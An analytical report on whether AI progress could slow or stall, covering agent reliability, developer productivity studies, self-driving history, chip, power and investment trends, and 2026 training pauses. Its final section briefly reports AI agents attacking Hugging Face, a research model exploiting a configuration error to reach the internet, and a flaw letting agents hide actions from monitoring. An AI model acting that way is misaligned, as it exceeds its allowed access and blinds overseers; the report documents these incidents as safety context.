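A rough calculation shows how a 12-fold gain for individuals could shrink to a doubling for the company. Suppose AI makes three-quarters of research work 12 times as fast and does nothing for the rest. Research then takes 0.25 + 0.75/12, or about 31%, of the original time, which makes it 3.2 times as fast. Suppose also that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from research and half from growth in compute, which continues at its old pace. Total progress would then be 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 2.1 times as fast as before.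 These shares are invented, and the calculation assumes that ideas do not get harder to find. But it shows that the staff's estimate for the work AI helps them with and METR's estimate for the company could both be right.

In this example, even if AI made the same three-quarters of the work instantaneous, total progress could be no more than 2.5 times as fast as before. Any further speedup would require AI to take over some of the remaining quarter. If that quarter consists of the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked, the acceleration could level off there, though models would still be improving faster than they did in 2024.

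### What would change first if progress slowed

Laboratories would probably see a slowdown before the public did. Anthropic had scores for its new models before customers could use them, so it would see a series of disappointing scores first, but it would need time to be sure that progress had slowed. METR had data from about a year of faster growth, and its estimate of the acceleration still ranges from 1.5 to 2.8.

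The earliest sign of a slowdown would depend on its cause. If chips were the limit, researchers would wait longer to run experiments, and the number of experiments per person might stop rising even as agents produced more code. If judgement were the limit, agents would keep improving at jobs such as monitoring training runs, but people would have to intervene in long tasks as often as before. Repeating Kirgis and colleagues' "shadow evaluations" with each new generation of models could detect this. A shortage of useful training tasks would probably appear as smaller gains from each round of reinforcement learning, which only the developer can see.

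How much companies use AI is a poor early warning of a stall. Lines of code, tokens and the number of agents could all keep rising during one, because companies can buy more AI work even if its quality no longer improves.

Safety restrictions can also look like technical limits. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Data on the company's best model alone would have shown a steep decline, although total chip use for this training barely changed.

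## What happens when AI systems are put to work

AI has so far changed what people produce outside the labs that build it less than its test scores would suggest. The systems may be less capable than they look, or organisations may need time to learn how to use them. Neither explanation means that progress has stalled, but slow adoption could contribute to a stall by leaving developers with too little revenue and too few examples of how their systems fail.

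### Why use lags behind capability

An unreliable system can still save time if its mistakes are easy to find. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes and an agent gets it right 80% of the time. If checking the result takes 10 minutes and the person redoes the failures, the task takes 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 minutes on average. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 62 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. Even an agent that succeeded 99% of the time would only reduce this to about 51 minutes, so the large saving comes when people trust the agent enough to stop checking.

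Trust is hard to establish when failures are rare. A system that mishandles one customer in 1,000 has a 90% chance of handling 100 test customers without a mistake. Whoever stops checking also becomes liable for the failures. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline owed only a few hundred dollars, but a hospital could owe far more for bad advice.

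Organisations also have to change how they work. When factories first bought electric motors, many used one large motor to turn the shafts that a steam engine had turned. The bigger gains came decades later, once owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Some steps may still need people even after such changes, because the law requires a person to approve the result or because people have to agree on what they want.

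### How reliability falls as tasks get longer

An agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% time horizon, and most employers need better odds. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simple way to work out how much shorter the tasks must then be. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so the agent has a half-life, which equals its 50% horizon h. Its chance of completing a task of length t is

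P = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a half-life of two hours succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. This pattern would arise if each task were a long chain of steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole task. Ord therefore suspects that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes.

Solving the formula for t gives the longest task an agent can do at a required success rate p:

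t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The last column of the table applies this to Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on METR's original set of tasks.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Predicted for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 0.322 | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 0.152 | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 25 seconds |

Raising an agent's success rate on tasks of a given length from 50% to 99% requires about six doublings of its time horizon. When Ord wrote, horizons were doubling every seven months, so he expected agents to reach 99% about four years after reaching 50%. At the pace observers estimated in early 2026, six doublings would take less than two years.

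METR measured an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, less than a third of what Ord's model predicts. The 50% horizon was almost 11 times as long, whereas Ord's model implies a ratio of about three. For earlier AI systems, METR's original paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the ratio was usually between four and six. The paper also found that agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information, both of which are common in ordinary jobs.

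In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind and accepted a reanalysis of METR's data in which the chance of failure falls as a task continues. Agents would then do worse on short tasks than his first model predicted, and better on very long ones. But two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20, so he calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". For Claude Opus 4.5, the table gives a 99% horizon of 4 minutes, while a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two measured horizons, gives about 7 seconds.

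The failure rate may only appear to fall. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same curve can appear when some tasks are simply harder than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the rest. It succeeds on 56% of two-hour tasks overall. If a single constant failure rate applied to all tasks, it would succeed on 31% of four-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 41% because it still completes most of the easier ones. The failure rate therefore seems to fall even though it is constant within every task.

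Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. Zhao also analyzed METR's first data release and found evidence against a falling failure rate for five leading models. But this result depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, and the result for the later release varies with how METR obtained the human completion times.

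An agent that keeps failing on the same tasks may be very reliable on the others. A company that learns which tasks the agent does reliably can safely delegate those, even if the agent's average success rate is only 80%. Learning this takes experience with the company's own work, which is another reason use lags behind capability.

### The long delay of self-driving cars

In 2016 several companies expected self-driving cars to become common within a few years, but Ford, Lyft and Tesla all missed the dates they gave. Ford planned to put large numbers of cars without steering wheels into ride-hailing services by 2021. John Zimmer, a co-founder of Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

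By early 2018, self-driving test cars could handle ordinary traffic, but unusual situations still caused trouble. That March, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was not watching the road. Investigators found that the software kept reclassifying Herzberg and that its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

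*Self-driving cars are headed toward an AI roadblock*, an article from the same year, reported fears that reliable systems could be decades away. It attributed the problem to deep learning's need for examples of nearly every situation. According to the article, a network that has seen house cats and jaguars still needs thousands of pictures of ocelots to recognise one. Streets produce so many kinds of rare events that, on this view, no company could collect enough examples.

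Many companies gave up on developing self-driving cars. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and Lyft did the same in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding the self-driving company Argo AI in 2022. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

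Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, kept going and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It did not report its first million miles without a human driver until early 2023. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions in those miles that would normally have required a police report.

The service then grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. eWeek thought the number could reach a million by early 2026 if growth continued at that rate. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reported just over 500,000 in 2026, across 15 markets. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September. Nearly half of the miles Waymo drove there had no passenger, which makes each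 paid ride more expensive to provide.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and were adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers. The difference was largest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404.

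Most of these figures come from Waymo, although its research has passed peer review and it must report crashes to federal authorities. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so their record is weak evidence of how they would do elsewhere. There are also few severe crashes to compare. Up to March, Waymo reported 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%, or about 3 crashes instead of 50.

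Proving that a self-driving car is safe can take much longer than making it safe. If a fleet drives n miles without a certain kind of crash, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n per mile. With no injury crashes, a fleet could show in less than a million miles that its injury crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. But American drivers cause only a little over one death per 100 million miles, so the same test for deaths would take roughly 240 million miles with no deaths. Waymo did not reach that distance until 2026.

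The case looks much more like a delay than a stall. Driverless cars were carrying paying passengers within a few years of some experts saying they might be a generation away, and their use has grown steadily since. However, the technology survived the years of slow visible progress largely because Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, could afford to keep funding it. If Alphabet had given up too, a large driverless service might have taken much longer to arrive, and people would probably cite the field as an example of a stall.

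Other uses of AI need not take as long as driverless cars. Nobody can review each turn before a car makes it, and the car's mistakes cannot be undone. A programmer can test an agent's code before customers depend on it, so software companies can use agents that are far less reliable than a driverless car has to be.

### Do programmers work faster with AI?

The most careful early test found that AI slowed programmers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. When it was, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude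 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

In a study of developers, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. Even afterwards, the developers believed AI had saved them 20%. Users' impressions are therefore poor evidence of how much AI helps, at least in work like this.

The researchers did not claim that the result applied to other settings or later models. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and large, mature projects have unwritten standards that an AI model may have no information about. The 95% confidence interval was also wide, from 2% to 39% longer.

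METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the new developers, but both confidence intervals include zero. The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who did held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI.

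Suppose AI halves the time for 40 out of 100 equally long tasks and does nothing for the other 60. The true saving is 20%. If developers don't submit 20 of the tasks where AI helps, the trial measures a saving of only 12.5%. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to do tedious tasks. Agents made time harder to record too, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR treats the new data as a sign that recent models speed up developers materially, but no longer considers this type of trial reliable.

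### How much extra code reaches users

Company records can follow many more people than a trial, but nobody assigns AI to those people at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double engineers' output within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

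Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of this increase could have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for trends that affected everyone by using coworkers whose AI use had not changed. This gave a more cautious estimate of a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows as developers gain experience.

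The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers were apparently not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers for 3.1 times as many pull requests. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, although this would not reveal code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

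AI increased output by 44% in code projects started since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. This difference could partly explain why Becker and colleagues found no gain in mature projects. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether more code leads to more software. They compared over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases (finished versions that people can install).

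Demirer and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks in the human work that follows coding. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which makes the two strong complements. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code, H is the human effort spent on reviewing and finishing it, and both start at 1. With 2.8 times as much code and no extra human effort, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Better coding models would hardly help at that point, but a model that took over some of the reviewing could help a lot.

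Even the extra releases may not be attracting more use. The economists also examined the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. More new apps appeared overall, but the total use of apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The data cannot show whether the new apps are poor or people need longer to discover them. The study also excludes software that companies build for themselves, which may account for some of the benefit.

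### Whole projects and whole companies

AI also looks much weaker when a test covers an entire project. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects, such as designing a product or making an animation, that professionals had already been paid to complete. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

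A month earlier OpenAI had published GDPval, which covers tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compared work by professionals and AI models without knowing which was which, and they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in nearly half of the comparisons. The two tests used models of roughly the same generation, so most of the difference in scores comes from the work. GDPval gives the model a precise request and the files it needs, while the freelance projects were longer and often required images, video or 3D designs. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the scores are now useful mainly for comparing these two kinds of work.

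Surveys of adoption disagree just as widely. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88% of organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of their business, but only 39% reported any effect on operating profit. The US Census Bureau found that about 9% of businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in mid-2025. The bureau's sample included very small firms, and its question left out uses such as drafting internal emails. McKinsey's respondents came from larger organisations and could count a single use in one department.

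Researchers can measure AI use more directly in programming by looking for AI-written code. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to recognise Python functions written by AI and ran it on more than 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. AI use is far more common in programming than in most other work, but even there its effect on finished products has been modest.

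### How slow use could slow research

Weak adoption is poor evidence about capability, because use can stay low while the technology improves, as it did for driverless cars before 2023. For this reason, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly and base their policy advice on that, distinguish advances in methods from their adoption.

Adoption provides some evidence about capability, and should provide more as models improve. A company that adopts a tool for one step of a job has to rearrange the other steps. A system that could do the whole job as reliably as a person would require much less rearrangement, and new firms could build their business around it from the start. If AI developers claimed to have such a system but hardly anyone had replaced any work with it several years later, the claim would probably be wrong.

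Slow adoption can also hold back research. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, spends $10 billion of it on research and has to triple that spending every year to keep improving its models at the same rate. After two years it needs $90 billion for research. If revenue has also tripled each year, the company earns $180 billion and can pay. If customers are slow to find uses and revenue grows by only 50% a year, it earns $45 billion, and investors have to cover at least half of the research spending. They may be willing to do so for a while, as Alphabet was with Waymo.

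Developers also learn what their systems get wrong by putting them to use. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 10 million miles, a fleet that has driven 1 million miles has only about a 10% chance of having encountered it. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter encounters it about five times in that period. Waymo's early cars were not reliable enough to drive in large numbers, so they could not gather the experience they needed to become reliable easily. Simulation and human safety drivers helped the company get past this stage, but both cost money and brought in little revenue.

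AI companies can get feedback more easily in software and AI research because they can use their own models for that work. OpenAI's agents already work on thousands of tasks for its researchers, who see the failures directly. A lack of feedback is more likely to slow progress in work that AI companies do not do themselves, such as treating patients or running a building site. For this work, developers depend on outside organisations to try systems that still make mistakes and to share records of what happened.

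## Whether chips, power, money and permission will keep growing

AI developers have improved their models partly by spending several times more on computing each year. They can't do this indefinitely, and some inputs are already growing more slowly than in 2023. Because the supply of chips and electricity is still rising fast, a gradual slowdown is more likely than an abrupt stop, unless investors withdraw or governments prevent construction.

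### How much progress has depended on more compute

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance every year (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2). If budgets stayed flat, better chips would increase training compute only about 1.5-fold a year. If costs keep rising at the same rate, a $500 million training run becomes a $6 billion one after two years and a $75 billion one after four.

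Part of the extra cost comes from the length of training runs, which has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs will reach nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, developers usually get better results by starting later with newer chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

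Training compute does not explain all recent gains. The best ECI score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared in September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterwards, while training compute kept growing an estimated fivefold a year. But reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning and experiments all use compute too, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some better algorithms help mainly in large models. Most developers no longer disclose how much compute they use, so there is little public data on the newest models. The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

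### Chips and memory

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading developers have increased their computing power faster than this by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together then used 15–20% of all AI compute in operation.

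If the two companies had 20% of the chip supply and kept growing fourfold a year while the total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the chip supply. To keep that supply growing fourfold a year, the world would have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 each year (4 ÷ 1.49). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029, which is around 7% of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

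The world's stock of AI computing power would keep growing even if annual spending on chips stopped rising. Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year, and annual spending then stays flat while chips keep improving by 49% a year. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock would double in the next year, then grow by 74% and 63% in the two years after that. This is why Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, although it expects the leading developers' compute to grow more slowly.

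Chips also need fast memory. For each token a model writes, the parameters it uses have to be read from memory, so a chip that reads 3 terabytes a second can go through 100 gigabytes of parameters about 30 times a second, however fast it calculates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the combined memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year, so it has not fallen behind computing power. The supply of chips that compete with Nvidia's is growing too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of those it shipped the quarter before.

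### Electricity and the forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. It examined four constraints: electricity, chip manufacturing, data and latency (delays as chips exchange results during training). Electricity would probably become the limit first, followed by chip manufacturing. Latency would not matter until runs were at least 15 times larger than the estimate. How much a shortage of text data limits training depends on how well substitutes for new human writing work.

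A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 400 times as large as Grok 4's. It would take 21 million chips running for nine months, if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100. Together they would have about as much computing power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. The world will probably have enough chips by 2030, but a single developer would have to gather enough of them and find the power to run them.

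Electricity is still a serious constraint. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company's internal forecast for 2027 is more than 10. Builders can finish a gigawatt site in about two years, but new power plants and transmission lines often take longer. Some large sites are late, and Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for small sites of 20–30 megawatts as a result. Small sites can serve customers well, but a developer would need dozens to match one large campus and would have to coordinate a training run across all of them.

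Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, still considered growth to 2030 feasible. It identified investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. By late 2026 there were early signs of trouble with investors, regulation and energy.

### What slower compute growth would delay

If compute grows g-fold a year, the time it takes to grow M-fold is

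T = ln(M) / ln(g)

The table compares fivefold growth with twofold growth.

| Increase in compute | Years at fivefold growth | Years at twofold growth | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 times | 2.9 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| 400 times (Grok 4 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP) | 3.7 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

The delay is shorter if the slowdown starts later. If compute grows fivefold a year for two more years, it rises 25-fold, and a developer needs only another fourfold increase to reach 100 times the starting level. At twofold annual growth that takes two years, so the total delay is about 1.1 years instead of 3.8.

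The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a more severe slowdown, in which training compute grows three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Repeating the scaling developers achieved in the six years after ChatGPT would then take another 20–25 years. Growth of fivefold a year would fall to about 1.5- to 1.7-fold, close to what better chips alone would provide.

To estimate the effect on capability, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a model in which time horizons depend on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that

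growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant and both rates are logarithmic. If compute growth fell from fivefold to twofold, its logarithmic rate would fall to 43% of the old one (ln 2 ÷ ln 5). A time horizon that had doubled every four months would then double about every nine.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members used similar algorithms but different amounts of compute. After they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, a shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizons. The fit levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They consider the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

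One projection uses OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its own spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach the same horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than on the old trend. The 80% delay is longer because 80% horizons are shorter today, so more of their growth would have to happen after the slowdown.

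The forecast dates already look too late. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. At the pace observers estimated then, an AI model would reach one working month, about 167 hours, in spring 2027. The forecasting model also assumes that only compute for experiments limits research on algorithms, so extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. It therefore rules out a takeoff on fixed hardware by assumption. Anthropic's acceleration is evidence that gains can speed up without faster growth in training compute, but it does not show that they would continue if compute growth collapsed.

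### Who pays for the growth

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other long-term assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft had the money to spend as planned, but lowered its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

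The four companies have nearly reached the limit of what their existing businesses can fund. They invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $498 billion of cash from operations, according to calculations in the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, their cash from operations exceeded their investment by $144 billion. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter. The four companies' market value fell by nearly $900 billion after they published their results. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion the same way.

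Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to increase their investment by 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion. If each dollar also buys 49% more computing power, new capacity would grow about 2.4-fold, almost as fast as now. However, Oracle expects its investment to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to the Taiwanese news report *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (聯合新聞網, 2026).

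Developers will eventually have to justify this investment with revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. This growth is strong evidence that customers want the models.

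But Anthropic's revenue growth is slowing. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $11.5 billion for the second quarter, and the nine-month total leaves $4.7 billion for the first, so revenue grew by more than 140% between those two quarters. Even at 47% a quarter, revenue would rise almost fivefold in a year. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s monster IPO is coming. Here’s what to know* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors not to expect growth like that of early 2026 to continue.

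Anthropic has also committed to spend far more than it earns, with about $895 billion in agreements to buy or lease goods and services, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $81.3 billion in its November stock market debut, not counting any extra shares the underwriters chose to buy. It can therefore pay next year's bills even if growth disappoints, but the later commitments depend on revenue it does not yet have.

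### How a shortage of money could cause a stall

A financial stall could begin with a revenue forecast that turns out too high. Suppose a developer expects to earn $150 billion next year and commits $100 billion to computing, half for customers and half for research, but earns only $90 billion. If its contracts, like many of this kind, require payment whether or not it uses the capacity, it has to find another $10 billion, plus money for salaries and other costs.

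Raising that money now costs more. If the share price has halved, the developer must sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount. If lenders want 10% interest instead of 6%, each $100 billion of debt costs an extra $4 billion a year. The developer keeps the computing that serves paying customers and cancels plans for larger training clusters. A large data centre takes about two years to build, so the effect on training may not appear until the cancelled cluster would have opened. The next model then improves less, customers have less reason to pay more for it, and revenue again falls short of expectations.

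This sequence would cause a slowdown before it caused a stall. The chips companies had already bought would still work, and stronger competitors could rent them cheaply, as internet companies later used the fibre-optic cable left over from the telecoms crash of 2001. Researchers could also keep improving algorithms on existing hardware. Capability would stall for years only if those gains also stopped.

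Some of the financial conditions for such a sequence were present in the autumn of 2026. AI shares had fallen steeply, and *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes higher borrowing costs and delayed listings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year, though he cited safety concerns, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). Investors still bought Anthropic's shares, which closed 17% above the offer price on their first day while US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Capital had become more expensive but was still available to a large developer with growing revenue.

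Yoshua Bengio warned of a crash that would start with the technology. He told The Guardian there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", some unforeseen difficulty that researchers could not solve quickly. Meanwhile, people investing trillions expect AI to keep advancing at about its current pace. But he also called a stall "a minority scenario".

In this argument, investors' expectations matter as much as the technology. Landymore quotes David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who thinks nothing short of AGI would justify companies' proposed investments. If he is right, even a slowdown could cause a crash. The technology analyst Benedict Evans disagrees, arguing that AI could transform advertising, search and software without reaching AGI. He compared AI investment with that of the oil and gas industry, which invests about $600 billion a year. The four largest cloud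 companies have since passed that figure by themselves, so the comparison is less reassuring than it was.

A crash could also spread through the cross-ownership that worries the European Central Bank. Amazon, for example, has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services. If Anthropic's revenue fell short, Amazon could lose both a large customer and part of the value of its stake in Anthropic.

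### Training pauses in 2026

Developers also stopped some training by choice in 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It cited its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July and signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

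In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Both of OpenAI's pauses have ended, but Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next frontier model until January.

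These pauses are not evidence of a technical limit, because OpenAI stopped out of concern about what its models could do and described their capabilities as "rapidly accelerating". Outside testers had independently found dangerous cyber capabilities in Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after training resumed, which makes it less likely that the company was using safety as an excuse for a disappointing model. A technical limit would more likely show up as poor results from completed training runs.

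Short pauses also delay progress by less than their own length. Builders keep working on data centres and suppliers keep delivering chips, so the first training run after a pause can be larger than the one it replaced. Permanent safeguards, however, use resources continuously. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. With a fixed number of chips, this reduces useful work by about a sixth, equivalent to a one-time loss of six weeks of progress at fivefold annual growth.

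More pauses are possible. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If developers kept such a promise through a long series of safety problems, or governments agreed to coordinate a slowdown, progress could be much slower than the technology allowed.

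### Votes against data centres and limits on the grid

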